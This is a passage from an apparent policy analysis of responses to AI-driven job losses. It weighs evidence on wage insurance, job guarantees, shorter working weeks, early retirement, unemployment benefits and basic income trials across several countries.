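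The 2005 figure of $3.5 billion is a poor guide to the cost of mass displacement, because at $10,000 per person a year it covers only 350,000 people at a time. Covering five million people would cost $50 billion a year before any savings. The United States could afford that, but finding five million lower-paid jobs for them to take would be a bigger problem.

Wage insurance pays only people who find another job, so it helps workers whom AI pushes into lower-paid jobs much more than those it leaves without work. Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) therefore recommends it, along with retraining and longer unemployment benefits, if AI raises unemployment only briefly. If joblessness is widespread and lasting, Marinescu would emphasize an income guarantee. Anthropic would keep wage insurance even if unemployment rose above historical peaks, with higher caps and longer payments, but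 as one of several kinds of income support. Marinescu's emphasis seems right, because the people in most trouble would then have no new wage for the insurance to top up.

Wage insurance also does not cover people who have never had a steady job, because they have no previous wage to insure. Young people who cannot find a first job because of AI would get nothing.

### Guaranteed jobs

Governments can also hire people themselves, as Sweden and the United States did with public works in the 1930s. Job guarantees are popular in polls, and they lower the official unemployment rate because people in guaranteed jobs count as employed.

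The best evidence on guaranteed jobs from a rich country comes from Marienthal, the Austrian village whose jobless Jahoda and colleagues studied in the 1930s. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates a pilot that ran from October 2020 to March 2024 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes the village. The public employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants spent about eight weeks preparing. Most then worked on local projects for a social enterprise, and all earned at least the collectively bargained minimum. They could refuse and keep their unemployment benefits, but nobody who got as far as a job offer turned it down.

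Kasy and Lehner paired up similar participants and chose at random which of each pair would start work four months before the other. They compared the two groups of 31 before the second had started. The early group had an average income of €1,280 a month, against €888 for the later group. They were also more active, felt more recognised by others and were more satisfied with their lives. Their physical health and their attitudes to risk and trust did not change detectably. A few months of work is unlikely to change those, so this suggests that participants were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

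Kasy and Lehner tested whether the guaranteed jobs displaced other people's jobs by comparing the town with a weighted average of similar towns. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, more than in any of the 25 comparison towns, and short-term unemployment did not clearly rise. Total unemployment fell by about one point, but this evidence is weaker because roughly three in ten of the comparison towns did at least as well without a guarantee. People unemployed for less than nine months did not seem to search less for work while they waited to qualify.

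Participants worked an average of 771 days over three and a half years, against 216 for similar people in other towns. About 93% of the extra days were in subsidised jobs. Ordinary employment rose by 17%, or only 29 days. Few people moved into regular work, and the programme's organisers did not expect them to.

The guarantee added little to public spending because Austria was already paying these people unemployment benefits. Spending came to €1,092 a month per person, compared with €850 in the other towns, and part of it returned to the state in taxes. The extra cost would be much larger in the United States, where regular unemployment benefits usually last six months at most. The pilot began with only 62 people in a labour force of about 4,000. At 20% unemployment, the town would have needed around 800 jobs.

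Argentina has run a programme on roughly that scale. In 2002, with more than 20% of the workforce unemployed, it began paying jobless heads of households with children 150 pesos a month, about three-quarters of the minimum wage, for 20 hours a week of community work or training. The programme, *Jefes*, had about two million participants within roughly a year. Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion compared them with applicants who had not yet joined and found that it reduced unemployment and extreme poverty. But as many participants would otherwise have been outside the labour force as would have been unemployed, so a guarantee may need many more places than there are unemployed people. Many families also took part despite being ineligible, while other eligible families got nothing. *Jefes* was an emergency programme, and the government wound it down as the economy recovered.

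India has the largest permanent scheme. A 2005 law known as MGNREGA promised each rural household 100 days of unskilled manual work a year. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a reform that improved how the scheme ran and that one state introduced first in randomly chosen areas. Earnings in participating households rose by 14%, and 86% of the gain came from outside the scheme. Private employers had to pay more because workers now had a better alternative, yet private employment also rose. Where a cheap machine could do the work, employers might respond to higher wages by buying the machine.

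A new law replaced MGNREGA on 1 July 2026. The Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that households are now entitled to 125 days of work. Anyone who asks for work must get it within 15 days or receive an allowance of at least a quarter of the wage, rising later to half. States may suspend the work for up to 60 days a year so that farmers can find labour at sowing and harvest. *Viksit Bharat* (2026) describes this as protecting both farmers and workers.

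The right to work now lasts longer on paper, but states have more reason to ration it. Most states now pay 40% of the costs, plus the full allowance when they fail to provide work. PRS Legislative Research, an Indian research group, estimates that states would have paid more than six times as much in 2025–26 under this split, according to Hindustan Times (2026). *Employment generation slowed under VB-G Ram G* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports official figures showing significantly fewer workdays than a year earlier, although the new law was only five weeks old when the figures came out. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the law. In August it closed a case about wages and left the petitioner free to bring a challenge, according to *'MNREGA Did Wonderful Job,' Says Supreme Court Disposing Plea On Wages* (Jain, 2026).

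American proposals are more ambitious and much further from becoming law. On 17 September 2026 Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a House resolution calling for an enforceable right to a job with good pay and health care. The federal government would fund the jobs and local communities would run them (Office of Ayanna Pressley: *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee*, 2026). The resolution would not itself create a programme. In The American Prospect (2026), Representative Greg Casar called for a mass employment programme paid for by AI.

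Pressley's resolution would guarantee pay of at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). The median American wage was about $24 an hour in 2024, so the government would be offering more than roughly half of existing jobs paid then. Pressley's office welcomes the pressure this would put on low-wage employers. But it would also raise *w* wherever a firm is choosing between a person and a machine, so a guarantee meant to protect people from automation could speed it up. Employing everyone out of work at 20% unemployment would cost about $1.8 trillion a year in wages alone, roughly a quarter of current federal spending.

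A lower wage would avoid much of this. Edwards (2026) suggests a more modest version that would let people who lose their jobs choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme. Edwards thinks the biggest obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed is health insurance, which many Americans get through their employer.

A job guarantee is the only one of these policies that could still work if AI did everything more cheaply than people, because the state can choose to employ people anyway. It would then have to decide what they should do. Under India's law, local officials must avoid labour-displacing machines "as far as practicable", which keeps people busy but makes the roads and ponds they build more expensive. Voters might accept that for a while, but participants might mind more if they knew a machine could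 do the job better. In Marienthal, where the work was meant to be useful, the gains in activity and recognition were fairly clear, but the gain in people's sense of shared purpose was too small to be sure of.

Pressley and Anthropic both favour jobs caring for children and old people, where it may still be worth paying a human. Those jobs are hard to do well, and a frail pensioner may not want a laid-off accountant as a carer.

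## Shorter working weeks and early retirement

If AI leaves less work, a government could try to spread the remaining hours among more people. The economist Alex Tabarrok points out that 40% unemployment and a three-day week for everyone come to the same number of working hours (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*). He also calculates that Americans' annual working hours have fallen by about 40% since 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment.

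The two scenarios differ in who gets paid. On a three-day week at today's hourly wage, everyone would earn 60% of their present pay. After 1870, hourly pay rose many times over as working hours fell, so people could take part of their growing income as free time. A government that shortened the week quickly to reduce unemployment would have to decide who paid for it.

### Can work be shared?

Most economists reject the idea that an economy has a fixed amount of work, which they call the "lump of labour fallacy". The amount depends on what labour costs and how much customers buy, and a shorter week can change both.

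Suppose a firm pays 70 people $1,000 each for a 40-hour week, or $70,000 for 2,800 hours. If the week falls to 35 hours at the same weekly pay, each hour costs 14.3% more ($28.57 instead of $25). To keep its 2,800 hours, the firm needs 80 people, and its wage bill rises to $80,000. If every employer hired in this way in an economy with 12.5% unemployment, everyone would have a job.

| Standard week | Rise in hourly cost at the same weekly pay | Unemployment the cut would absorb if total hours stayed the same |
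|---|---|---|
| 35 hours | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 20% |
| 24 hours | 66.7% | 40% |
| 15 hours | 166.7% | 62.5% |

John Maynard Keynes predicted in the 1930s that a 15-hour week would be possible by 2030.

Total hours would probably not stay the same, because firms facing higher costs raise their prices and sell less, or buy machines. Lars Calmfors and Michael Hoel showed in 1988 that work sharing can fail even if weekly pay falls along with hours. Some costs of employing a person do not depend on hours, such as recruitment, training and, in the United States, health insurance. If those come to $200 a week in the example, an hour of work costs $30 before the cut and $30.71 after it, although weekly pay has dropped to $875. Employers then find overtime more attractive than hiring.

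People may get more done per hour when they work fewer hours. If output per hour rose by 14.3%, the 35-hour week would cost the firm nothing, but the original 70 people could do all the work, so no jobs would be created. If weekly pay stays the same, the wage cost of producing a given output rises in proportion to the number of people needed to produce it. So a shorter week creates jobs only to the extent that it raises costs, which owners, customers, taxpayers or workers have to bear. Employers who dominate a local labour market and hold pay down may be an exception, because they could pay more out of profits and might attract people who cannot work long hours.

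### Countries that cut the week

West German unions began negotiating shorter working weeks in 1985, industry by industry, to raise employment. *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (Hunt, 1999) compared industries that cut hours by different amounts. It found that hourly pay rose enough to make up for the lost hours, as the unions had claimed, and that employment may have fallen as a result.

France tried shorter hours next. Askenazy's *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* says that unemployment well above 10% revived the idea there in the 1990s, although there was no evidence that shorter hours had created jobs in Germany or the Netherlands. A Socialist government elected in 1997 cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35 at the same monthly pay, which raised hourly pay by 11.4%. It also cut employers' payroll taxes, mainly on low wages. Firms with at least 20 workers had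 to comply in 2000 and smaller ones in 2002.

Carry, Montialoux and colleagues used this two-year gap in *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (2026) to compare firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18. The reform as a whole left the number of jobs unchanged and reduced total hours by 6%. Because firms differed in how many full-time staff they had and how much tax relief they could expect, the economists could separate the effect of the shorter week from that of the tax relief. They estimate that the shorter week alone would have cut employment by 4%, with the losses falling on lower-skilled workers, and that the tax relief offset this loss. The relief cost the state 63% of a year's wage for each job it saved.

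French government statisticians had earlier credited the reform with about 350,000 jobs, largely by comparing firms that adopted it early with those that did not. But the early adopters also received the tax relief, which is more likely to have caused any gain. Chemin and Wasmer (2009), in *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy*, instead compared Alsace-Moselle with the rest of France. The region has two extra public holidays dating from its time under German rule, and employers there counted them towards the cut in hours. Employment did not differ significantly between the two areas. But the cut in hours was only about 10% smaller in Alsace-Moselle, so the comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

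Portugal is a cleaner test because its government gave firms no compensation. In 1996 it passed a law cutting the standard week from 44 hours to 40 and barring firms from lowering monthly pay. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) compared firms with at least one affected worker to firms with none. In affected firms the hourly wage rose by 6% but output per hour by only 4.4%. Sales fell by 4% and employment by about 2%. Firms that had already shortened the week by agreement with unions lost neither jobs nor sales, because their output per hour rose as much as their hourly pay, but they did not add jobs either. They were probably the firms that could cut hours most cheaply.

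The Portuguese firms shrank by hiring fewer people, since the law made dismissal difficult. This may explain why other economists reached different conclusions about the same reform. *How working time reduction affects jobs and wages* (Raposo and van Ours, 2010) found that workers whose hours fell were less likely to lose their jobs, while people already working under 40 hours became more likely to lose theirs. *How a reduction of standard working hours affects employment dynamics* (2010) reports a positive effect on employment, because firms destroyed fewer jobs. Asai and colleagues argue that these studies overlooked the earlier union agreements. If they are right, the reform protected people who had jobs at the expense of people looking for work.

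*The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) pools the French and Portuguese laws with three others, in Italy, Belgium and Slovenia. Within each country, it compares industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with industries where few did. Hours per worker fell by 1.3% more in the heavily affected industries. If the lost hours had all gone to additional workers, employment there would have risen by the same 1.3%, which the results rule out. Employment fell by an estimated 2.3%, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The method cannot detect effects that spread through a whole economy, such as people spending more because they feel secure.

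The most encouraging case is the United States in 1933, when about a quarter of workers were unemployed. The Roosevelt administration asked firms to sign an agreement limiting the week to 35 hours, and urged consumers to shop only at firms displaying its Blue Eagle symbol. Nearly nine in ten establishments signed. *Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions* (Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2024) estimates that employment rose by about 24% within a month. *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (AEA, 2024) explains that this estimate is an upper limit because it covers only firms close to the new maximum, and that the gains faded after October as firms began to ignore the rule.

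Hourly pay rose in 1933 too, but weekly earnings still fell in the industries most affected. American workers shared their pay as well as their hours, unlike workers in the European reforms, which is probably part of why firms hired. Voters might accept that trade at 20% unemployment, but it would be hard to persuade people who felt safe in their jobs.

The French reform did not keep the government that introduced it in power, even though unemployment fell from over 10% in 1997 to about 8% in 2001, mostly because the economy grew. The prime minister, Lionel Jospin, came third in the 2002 presidential election, behind the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen. Conservative governments later loosened the overtime rules but kept the 35-hour threshold.

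### Four-day-week trials

Recent trials of a four-day week had much better results. In *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (2025), Fan, Schor and colleagues studied 2,896 employees in six English-speaking countries, at 141 organisations that moved to four days for six months without cutting pay. They found less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health. Twelve comparison companies showed no such pattern. The researchers had worried that people would rush to fit five days' work into four, but stress fell, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*.

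Employees rated their own well-being and knew that a good result might win them a permanent day off. The organisations were mostly small and had volunteered, as Common Dreams notes, and they had spent time reorganising their work beforehand. More than 90% of them kept the shorter week. The organisations resemble the Portuguese firms that cut hours by agreement, which chose to do so because it cost them little.

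The trials also weren't designed to create jobs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Viability of the Four-Day Workweek* describes the model as full pay for 80% of the hours while maintaining 100% productivity. A firm that meets that target has no reason to hire more staff. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Batut and colleagues doubt that voluntary experiments can measure the wider effects of shorter hours.

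Better well-being is still a good reason to shorten the working week. In *Should Friday be the New Saturday?*, Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan (2025) found that more than two-thirds of full-time workers in Germany work longer than they would like. They estimate that a 37-hour limit would be worth 0.6 to 1.2% of national output to the population. But people who are married, university-educated and well paid would gain the most, and they are not the people most in need of help when unemployment is high.

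### Shorter weeks paid for by AI

On 8 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano announced a new version of a bill to make 32 hours the standard American working week. *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way for workers to share the gains from AI. The change would take four years, and employers could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of it (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*). Firms would owe overtime at one and a half times the hourly rate after 32 hours. Someone who now earns $1,000 for 40 hours would earn $1,000 for 32, and 40 hours would cost the employer $1,375.

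The 32 Hour Workweek Act would do little for some of the people most exposed to AI. According to *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), from Mark Takano's office, the bill covers "nonexempt" employees, meaning those with a legal right to overtime pay. Salaried lawyers, accountants and many programmers have no such right.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), as quoted by NDTV, also proposes trials of a 32-hour week that hold output constant, after which firms would turn the saved hours into a permanent shorter week or extra paid leave. Mexico is cutting its standard week from 48 hours to 40 and Brazil is considering a cut, according to Carry and colleagues, though neither country was prompted by worries about AI. Spain's parliament rejected a cut in 2025.

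If AI raised productivity enough, firms could shorten the working week without cutting weekly pay or raising their wage bills. Suppose AI allows each of a firm's 100 employees to produce 25% more per hour, but customers do not want any more of what the firm sells. The firm then needs 3,200 hours of work a week instead of 4,000, so it can keep 80 people on 40 hours or all 100 on 32. If each employee still earns $1,000 a week, the wage bill would be $80,000 with layoffs and $100,000 with the shorter week. The shorter week would cost the firm no more than it already pays, but $20,000 a week more than layoffs would. The dispute is then over who gets that $20,000, and a firm that gives it to its workers can lose customers to a rival that does not. A law can require all domestic firms to adopt the shorter week at full pay, but it cannot bind foreign ones.

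A 25% gain in output per hour takes eleven years at 2% annual growth and between four and five years at 5%, provided workers take none of the gain as higher pay. Sataua reports that Juliet Schor, one of the researchers behind the four-day week trials, estimates that AI could allow 35 million Americans, 28% of the workforce, to move to a 32-hour week within a decade.

Firms are unlikely to shorten the working week on their own. Executives told Lichtenberg that they fill the time AI saves with more output, and the head of KPMG in the United States expects to employ more people. As long as customers buy the extra output, there is little unemployment for shorter weeks to reduce.

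A shorter week would work best for people whose output AI raises without replacing them. But nurses, carers and bus drivers produce little more per hour with AI, so their employers would need 25% more staff to provide the same service. This would create jobs, but taxpayers would fund many of them, and a laid-off programmer could not fill them immediately. When French public hospitals moved to a 35-hour week in 2002, they struggled to find enough nurses.

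A shorter week would make things worse for people whom AI can replace entirely. In the earlier example of a worker who costs $40,000 a year and a machine that costs $30,000, a 32-hour week at the same pay raises the cost of the same amount of human work to $50,000, which doubles the machine's cost advantage to $20,000. The Portuguese evidence is consistent with this, since job losses were larger in industries that used more machinery and other capital.

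### Early retirement

Governments can also shorten working lives. When unemployment rose across western Europe in the 1970s, many governments there paid older workers to leave the labour force. From 1972, France guaranteed an income to people laid off after 60. It extended the guarantee in 1977 to people who resigned, and in 1983 it lowered the normal retirement age from 65 to 60. From 1977, Britain paid older workers to retire if their employer replaced them with someone unemployed.

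Disability pensions served the same purpose less openly. Until 1987, Dutch officials could grant a full disability pension to someone who was only partly disabled but unlikely to find a job. Employers and unions preferred this to dismissals. By the early 1990s, about 900,000 people received disability benefits in a country with a labour force of about 7 million.

Some changes did little except lower the official unemployment count. In 1983 Britain stopped requiring unemployed men over 60 to register, which removed about 160,000 people from the total. The economists Jonathan Gruber and David Wise found that more than 70% of men aged 60 to 64 were in the labour force in most rich countries in the early 1960s. By the mid-1990s the share was under 20% in France, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands.

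Early retirement is expensive. Someone who earned €40,000 a year and retires at 55 on 65% of that costs the state €260,000 by age 65, before counting lost taxes. Disability benefits alone cost the Netherlands roughly 4% of national output at their height.

Young people gained little from this. In a 2010 study of 12 countries, Gruber, Wise and their colleagues found that youth employment did not rise when older people left work. If anything, the employment of young and old rose and fell together. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because economic growth helps both groups, and evidence from individual firms is less clear-cut. Tito Boeri, Pietro Garibaldi and Espen Moen found that after Italy abruptly raised its retirement ages in December 2011, firms with more employees who could no longer retire hired fewer young people, roughly one fewer for every five older workers who had to stay.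 If the same ratio held in reverse, a government would pay five pensions of €26,000, or €130,000 a year, to create one job for a young person.

Voters liked these schemes and punished politicians who withdrew them. When the Dutch government cut disability benefits in 1991, about 250,000 people protested in The Hague. In the 1994 election, the two governing parties lost 32 seats in the 150-seat parliament, partly over a separate plan to freeze state pensions. Denmark's prime minister, Poul Nyrup Rasmussen, promised before the 1998 election to leave early retirement alone, but cut it later that year. He lost the next election in 2001, though immigration also dominated that campaign. France raised its retirement age to 62 in 2010 and began moving it to 64 in 2023, but parliament suspended the increase in December 2025.

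This popularity is a reason to expect governments to try early retirement again. It turns an unemployed 58-year-old into a pensioner, and the German research suggests that many people become much more satisfied with their lives as a result. Early retirement would probably make lasting joblessness easier for voters to accept, but future governments would find it hard to stop paying the pensions.

Early retirement would also do less for the young now than it did in the 1980s. Firms seem to be using AI mainly to avoid hiring, and when a 58-year-old accountant retires, they can replace the accountant with software without dismissing anyone. A government could copy the British scheme and pay only when the employer hires a replacement, although some firms would name someone they had planned to hire anyway.

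## Unemployment benefits and basic income

Retraining, subsidies and shorter working weeks are ways of getting people into work, but if too little work is left, governments will also have to replace the income of people without jobs. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job, usually for a limited time, whereas a universal basic income (UBI) would pay everyone.

### Who the insurance misses

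In the United States, employers pay a tax on wages into state funds. Workers who lose a job through no fault of their own can claim part of their old pay each week while they look for another. States set the terms. Most pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Benefits in Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of the average weekly wage. Edwards points out that the country has no programme for people who are still unemployed when their benefits run out.

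Claimants generally need about 12 months of recorded earnings, which rules out most people looking for a first job and many part-time workers. Self-employed people usually cannot claim either, because no employer pays unemployment insurance tax for them. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* estimates that there were 16.5 million self-employed people in 2025. In 2024, about 1.2 million Americans went from high school into the labour market and another 1.2 million finished a bachelor's degree. Few of them could have claimed benefits if they had not found work.

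These gaps matter more for AI than for an ordinary recession, because AI seems to have reduced hiring without raising layoffs, and the insurance covers only layoffs. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people there take longer to find a job, not because they lose jobs faster. Fairlie and Wu found no rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026. Both findings can be right because official surveys sort unemployed people by their last occupation, and many new graduates have never had one.

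In 2022, almost 75% of unemployed Americans who might have qualified for benefits never applied. Munis (2026) reports in *AI job disruption is here* that many assume they are ineligible.

### When benefits run out

Slow hiring also means more claimants use up their benefits. The table applies the simple model of job losses and hiring, with 24% of jobless people finding work each month in the middle column and 9% in the last.

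| Benefits last | Still jobless when they end, at 4% unemployment | Still jobless when they end, at 10% unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 47% | 77% |
| 26 weeks | 19% | 57% |
| 52 weeks | 4% | 32% |
| 99 weeks | under 1% | 12% |

The real shares would be higher, because employers are less likely to hire people who have been out of work for a long time. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), people jobless for six months or more already make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic in most age and education groups, although the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025.

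### Longer benefits after 2008

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress extended benefits to as long as 99 weeks in the states with the highest unemployment. Longer benefits can slow people's job search because they lose the benefit when they start work. Someone who gets $400 a week and takes a $600 job is only $200 better off. Economists agreed that longer benefits can slow job search but disagreed about how much.

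Congress gave the longest benefits to the states with the most unemployment, so a simple comparison of states would overstate how much the benefits raised unemployment. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis avoided this problem in 2019 by using errors in the unemployment data. The length of a state's benefits depended on early estimates of its unemployment rate, and later revisions showed that some states had received longer benefits by mistake. Unemployment in those states was hardly any higher as a result. The economists concluded that the extensions raised US unemployment, which peaked at 10%, by at most 0.3 percentage points.

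Marcus Hagedorn, Iourii Manovskii and Kurt Mitman compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and estimated that ending the benefit extensions in December 2013 added 1.8 million jobs in 2014. The lower estimate of the harm is more convincing because it uses differences in benefits caused by statistical errors, which would not otherwise affect hiring, whereas neighbouring states can differ in their taxes, industries and much else.

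In 2019, Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records to show that claimants' spending fell by about 12% when their benefits ended, even though claimants knew the date in advance. They calculated that extending benefits does four times as much to protect spending as raising them. If that is right, a government expecting long spells of joblessness should extend benefits before it raises them.

When jobs are scarce, it also matters less if claimants put less effort into their job search, because someone else can fill the vacancy. Between 1988 and 1993, Austria extended benefits from one year to four for many workers aged 50 or over in certain regions. Rafael Lalive, Camille Landais and Josef Zweimüller found that these workers stayed unemployed longer, but that similar workers in the same regions who did not qualify got jobs faster.

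### Larger benefits in 2020 and 2021

The pandemic supplements were a harsher test because the first, $600 a week, left many claimants with more than they had earned at work. Ganong, Noel and colleagues found that the supplements increased spending greatly but slowed job-finding only a little. The Census Bureau calculated that unemployment benefits kept 5.5 million people out of poverty in 2020.

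In June 2021, many states ended the special benefits early. Kyle Coombs and colleagues followed the bank accounts of people who had been claiming that April. By early August, claimants in these states were 35 percentage points less likely to be on benefits than claimants elsewhere but only 4.4 points more likely to have a job, so about one in eight of those cut off had found work because of the change. On average, claimants lost $278 a week in benefits, earned $14 more and spent $145 less. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) cites other evidence that the benefits slowed the recovery in employment.

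Opening the system to self-employed people and others with short work records raised the share of unemployed people receiving benefits to as much as 88%. But states still ran the system, and about 90% of the unemployed got benefits in California, compared with 25% in Florida. More than a fifth of Florida claimants used up their entitlement during 2020, compared with 6% nationally.

### Mending the insurance

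In October 2026, Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers and extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). In the simple model, about a quarter of claimants would still be jobless after 52 weeks. If unemployment were just below 8.5%, about half would still be jobless when the usual 26 weeks of benefits ran out.

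A trigger at least removes the need to pass a new law in every crisis. Congress has temporarily extended benefits nine times because the permanent scheme for extending them has rarely worked as intended. *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the worker advocacy group NELP, uses the pandemic programmes to argue that Congress should reform the whole system rather than add another layer to it.

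Some politicians would prefer a separate fund for people displaced by AI. Mary Beech, in the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, lists the difficulties, including deciding who qualifies and persuading Congress to keep renewing the fund.

Other proposals would cover people who have never had a job. PERI's *Solidarity Insurance* would admit new entrants to the workforce, independent contractors and workers on strike. Equitable Growth discusses a "jobseeker's allowance", a modest weekly payment for people who are looking for work but do not qualify for unemployment insurance. The allowance would help a graduate who cannot find a first job, but it would still require people to look for work, which makes little sense if there are few jobs.

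### Four tests of regular cash

A universal basic income (UBI) would pay people regardless of why they are out of work. No country has a full UBI, so the evidence comes from smaller schemes. The nonprofit OpenResearch ran one of the largest recent American trials, partly funded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

| Scheme | Recipients | Payment | Length | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month | 3 years from November 2020 | 2,000 similar people on $50 a month |
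| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month, tax-free | 2 years, 2017–18 | About 173,000 others on the same basic benefit |
| Alaska | Nearly every resident, including children | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year | Every year since 1982 | Other American states |
| Kenya, long-term group | Every adult in 44 villages | $0.75 a day | 12 years from 2018 | 100 villages that got nothing |

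Researchers chose the recipients by lottery in all of these except Alaska, where the state pays a dividend from a fund built on its oil revenue.

### Effects on work

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the OpenResearch results. Participants' household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the payment raised it by 40%. Recipients became 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each extra dollar the recipient got, the household earned about 28 cents less. People spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not spend more time on child care or looking for work.

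Supporters of basic income often argue that it lets people hold out for a better job. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients stayed out of work 0.8 months longer, on top of an average of 7.8 months, but their next jobs were no better. The researchers call that delay small compared with the effect of longer unemployment benefits. It may be smaller partly because recipients kept the $1,000 when they took a job, whereas unemployment benefits stop.

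Finland tested that difference by replacing some unemployed people's basic benefit with a payment of the same size that they could keep if they found work. Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found no significant change in employment in the first year. In the second, recipients worked 78 days on average, about six more than the comparison group. But the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people at the start of 2018, so this result is hard to interpret. The prospect of losing benefits was apparently not the main thing keeping these people out of work.

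Alaska's dividend is the longest-running case and the closest to universal. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted average of similar states. They found no effect on total employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the share of people working part time. The dividend may lead some people to work less, but spending it also creates jobs. Corinth and Mayhew also cite a study by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn, who found that a 10% rise in income from the dividend reduced work by up to 1.8%, depending on the group. The effect is small in both studies, but the dividend is also small.

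*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports the first results from Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly makes the payments. After about two years, adults in villages receiving long-term payments worked as many hours as those in villages receiving none, but they did less wage labour on farms and more work for themselves. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their net revenues nearly doubled. Workers from outside the villages seem to have taken over the wage jobs, and farm wages rose.

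The Kenyan results are encouraging for poor countries, where many people could run a small shop if they had the money to stock it. They are less relevant to an American accountant whose work a machine now does. That accountant's main obstacle to starting a business is probably finding customers who would still pay for the service, rather than raising the money.

Smaller American trials have produced more favorable headlines. Corinth and Mayhew counted 122 guaranteed-income pilots that began between 2017 and 2025, of which 30 assigned people by lottery and published results on employment. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points in those 30, but it fell by 3.2 points in the four largest. Half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer. In a trial with about 150 recipients and 175 people in the comparison group, chance alone could easily move the result by 11 points in either direction.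 The pilots also lost track of 37% of their participants on average, while OpenResearch got survey responses from 96% near the end. The larger trials deserve more weight, so regular cash would probably reduce work somewhat in normal times.

### Effects on spending and health

People in the OpenResearch trial spent most of the money as it arrived, mainly on everyday goods and services. They reported higher well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress and food security also improved greatly at first, but these gains did not last. Recipients visited hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year. Sarah Miller told Route Fifty (*Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health*,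 2024) that governments wanting better health should start with health policy.

An earlier trial in Stockton, California, which paid 131 people $500 a month for two years, had better results. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) found that recipients had steadier incomes and reported better health than the comparison group. The OpenResearch trial was almost eight times larger and paid twice as much for longer, so its less positive results are more reliable.

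Finnish basic income recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, and people who were pleased with the payment may have been more likely to reply.

In Kenya, the payments reduced depression and raised total consumption by about 5%, mostly through more and better food. One group of villages got the same money as a single lump sum of about $500 per adult. Businesses there grew at least as much, but residents' mental health improved less than that of people who still had ten years of payments ahead. Security seems to have value in itself, at least for people who have very little.

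### Effects on political attitudes

The OpenResearch trial is also the best evidence on whether cash changes people's politics. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that an extra $1,000 a month left recipients' political preferences largely unchanged and had no effect on their political participation, even though richer people vote more. If the same is true of jobless people, cash would not reverse the withdrawal from politics that researchers saw in Marienthal.

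But the money came from a charity, so recipients had no politician to credit. Governments that pay people directly can win votes. In 2005, a new left-wing government in Uruguay began paying a monthly benefit to the poorest tenth of households. In a 2011 study, Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared families just above and just below the cut-off, and found that recipients were at least 11 percentage points more likely to prefer that government to the previous one. In Finland, recipients reported more trust in other people and in institutions, though the same caveat about who answered the survey applies.

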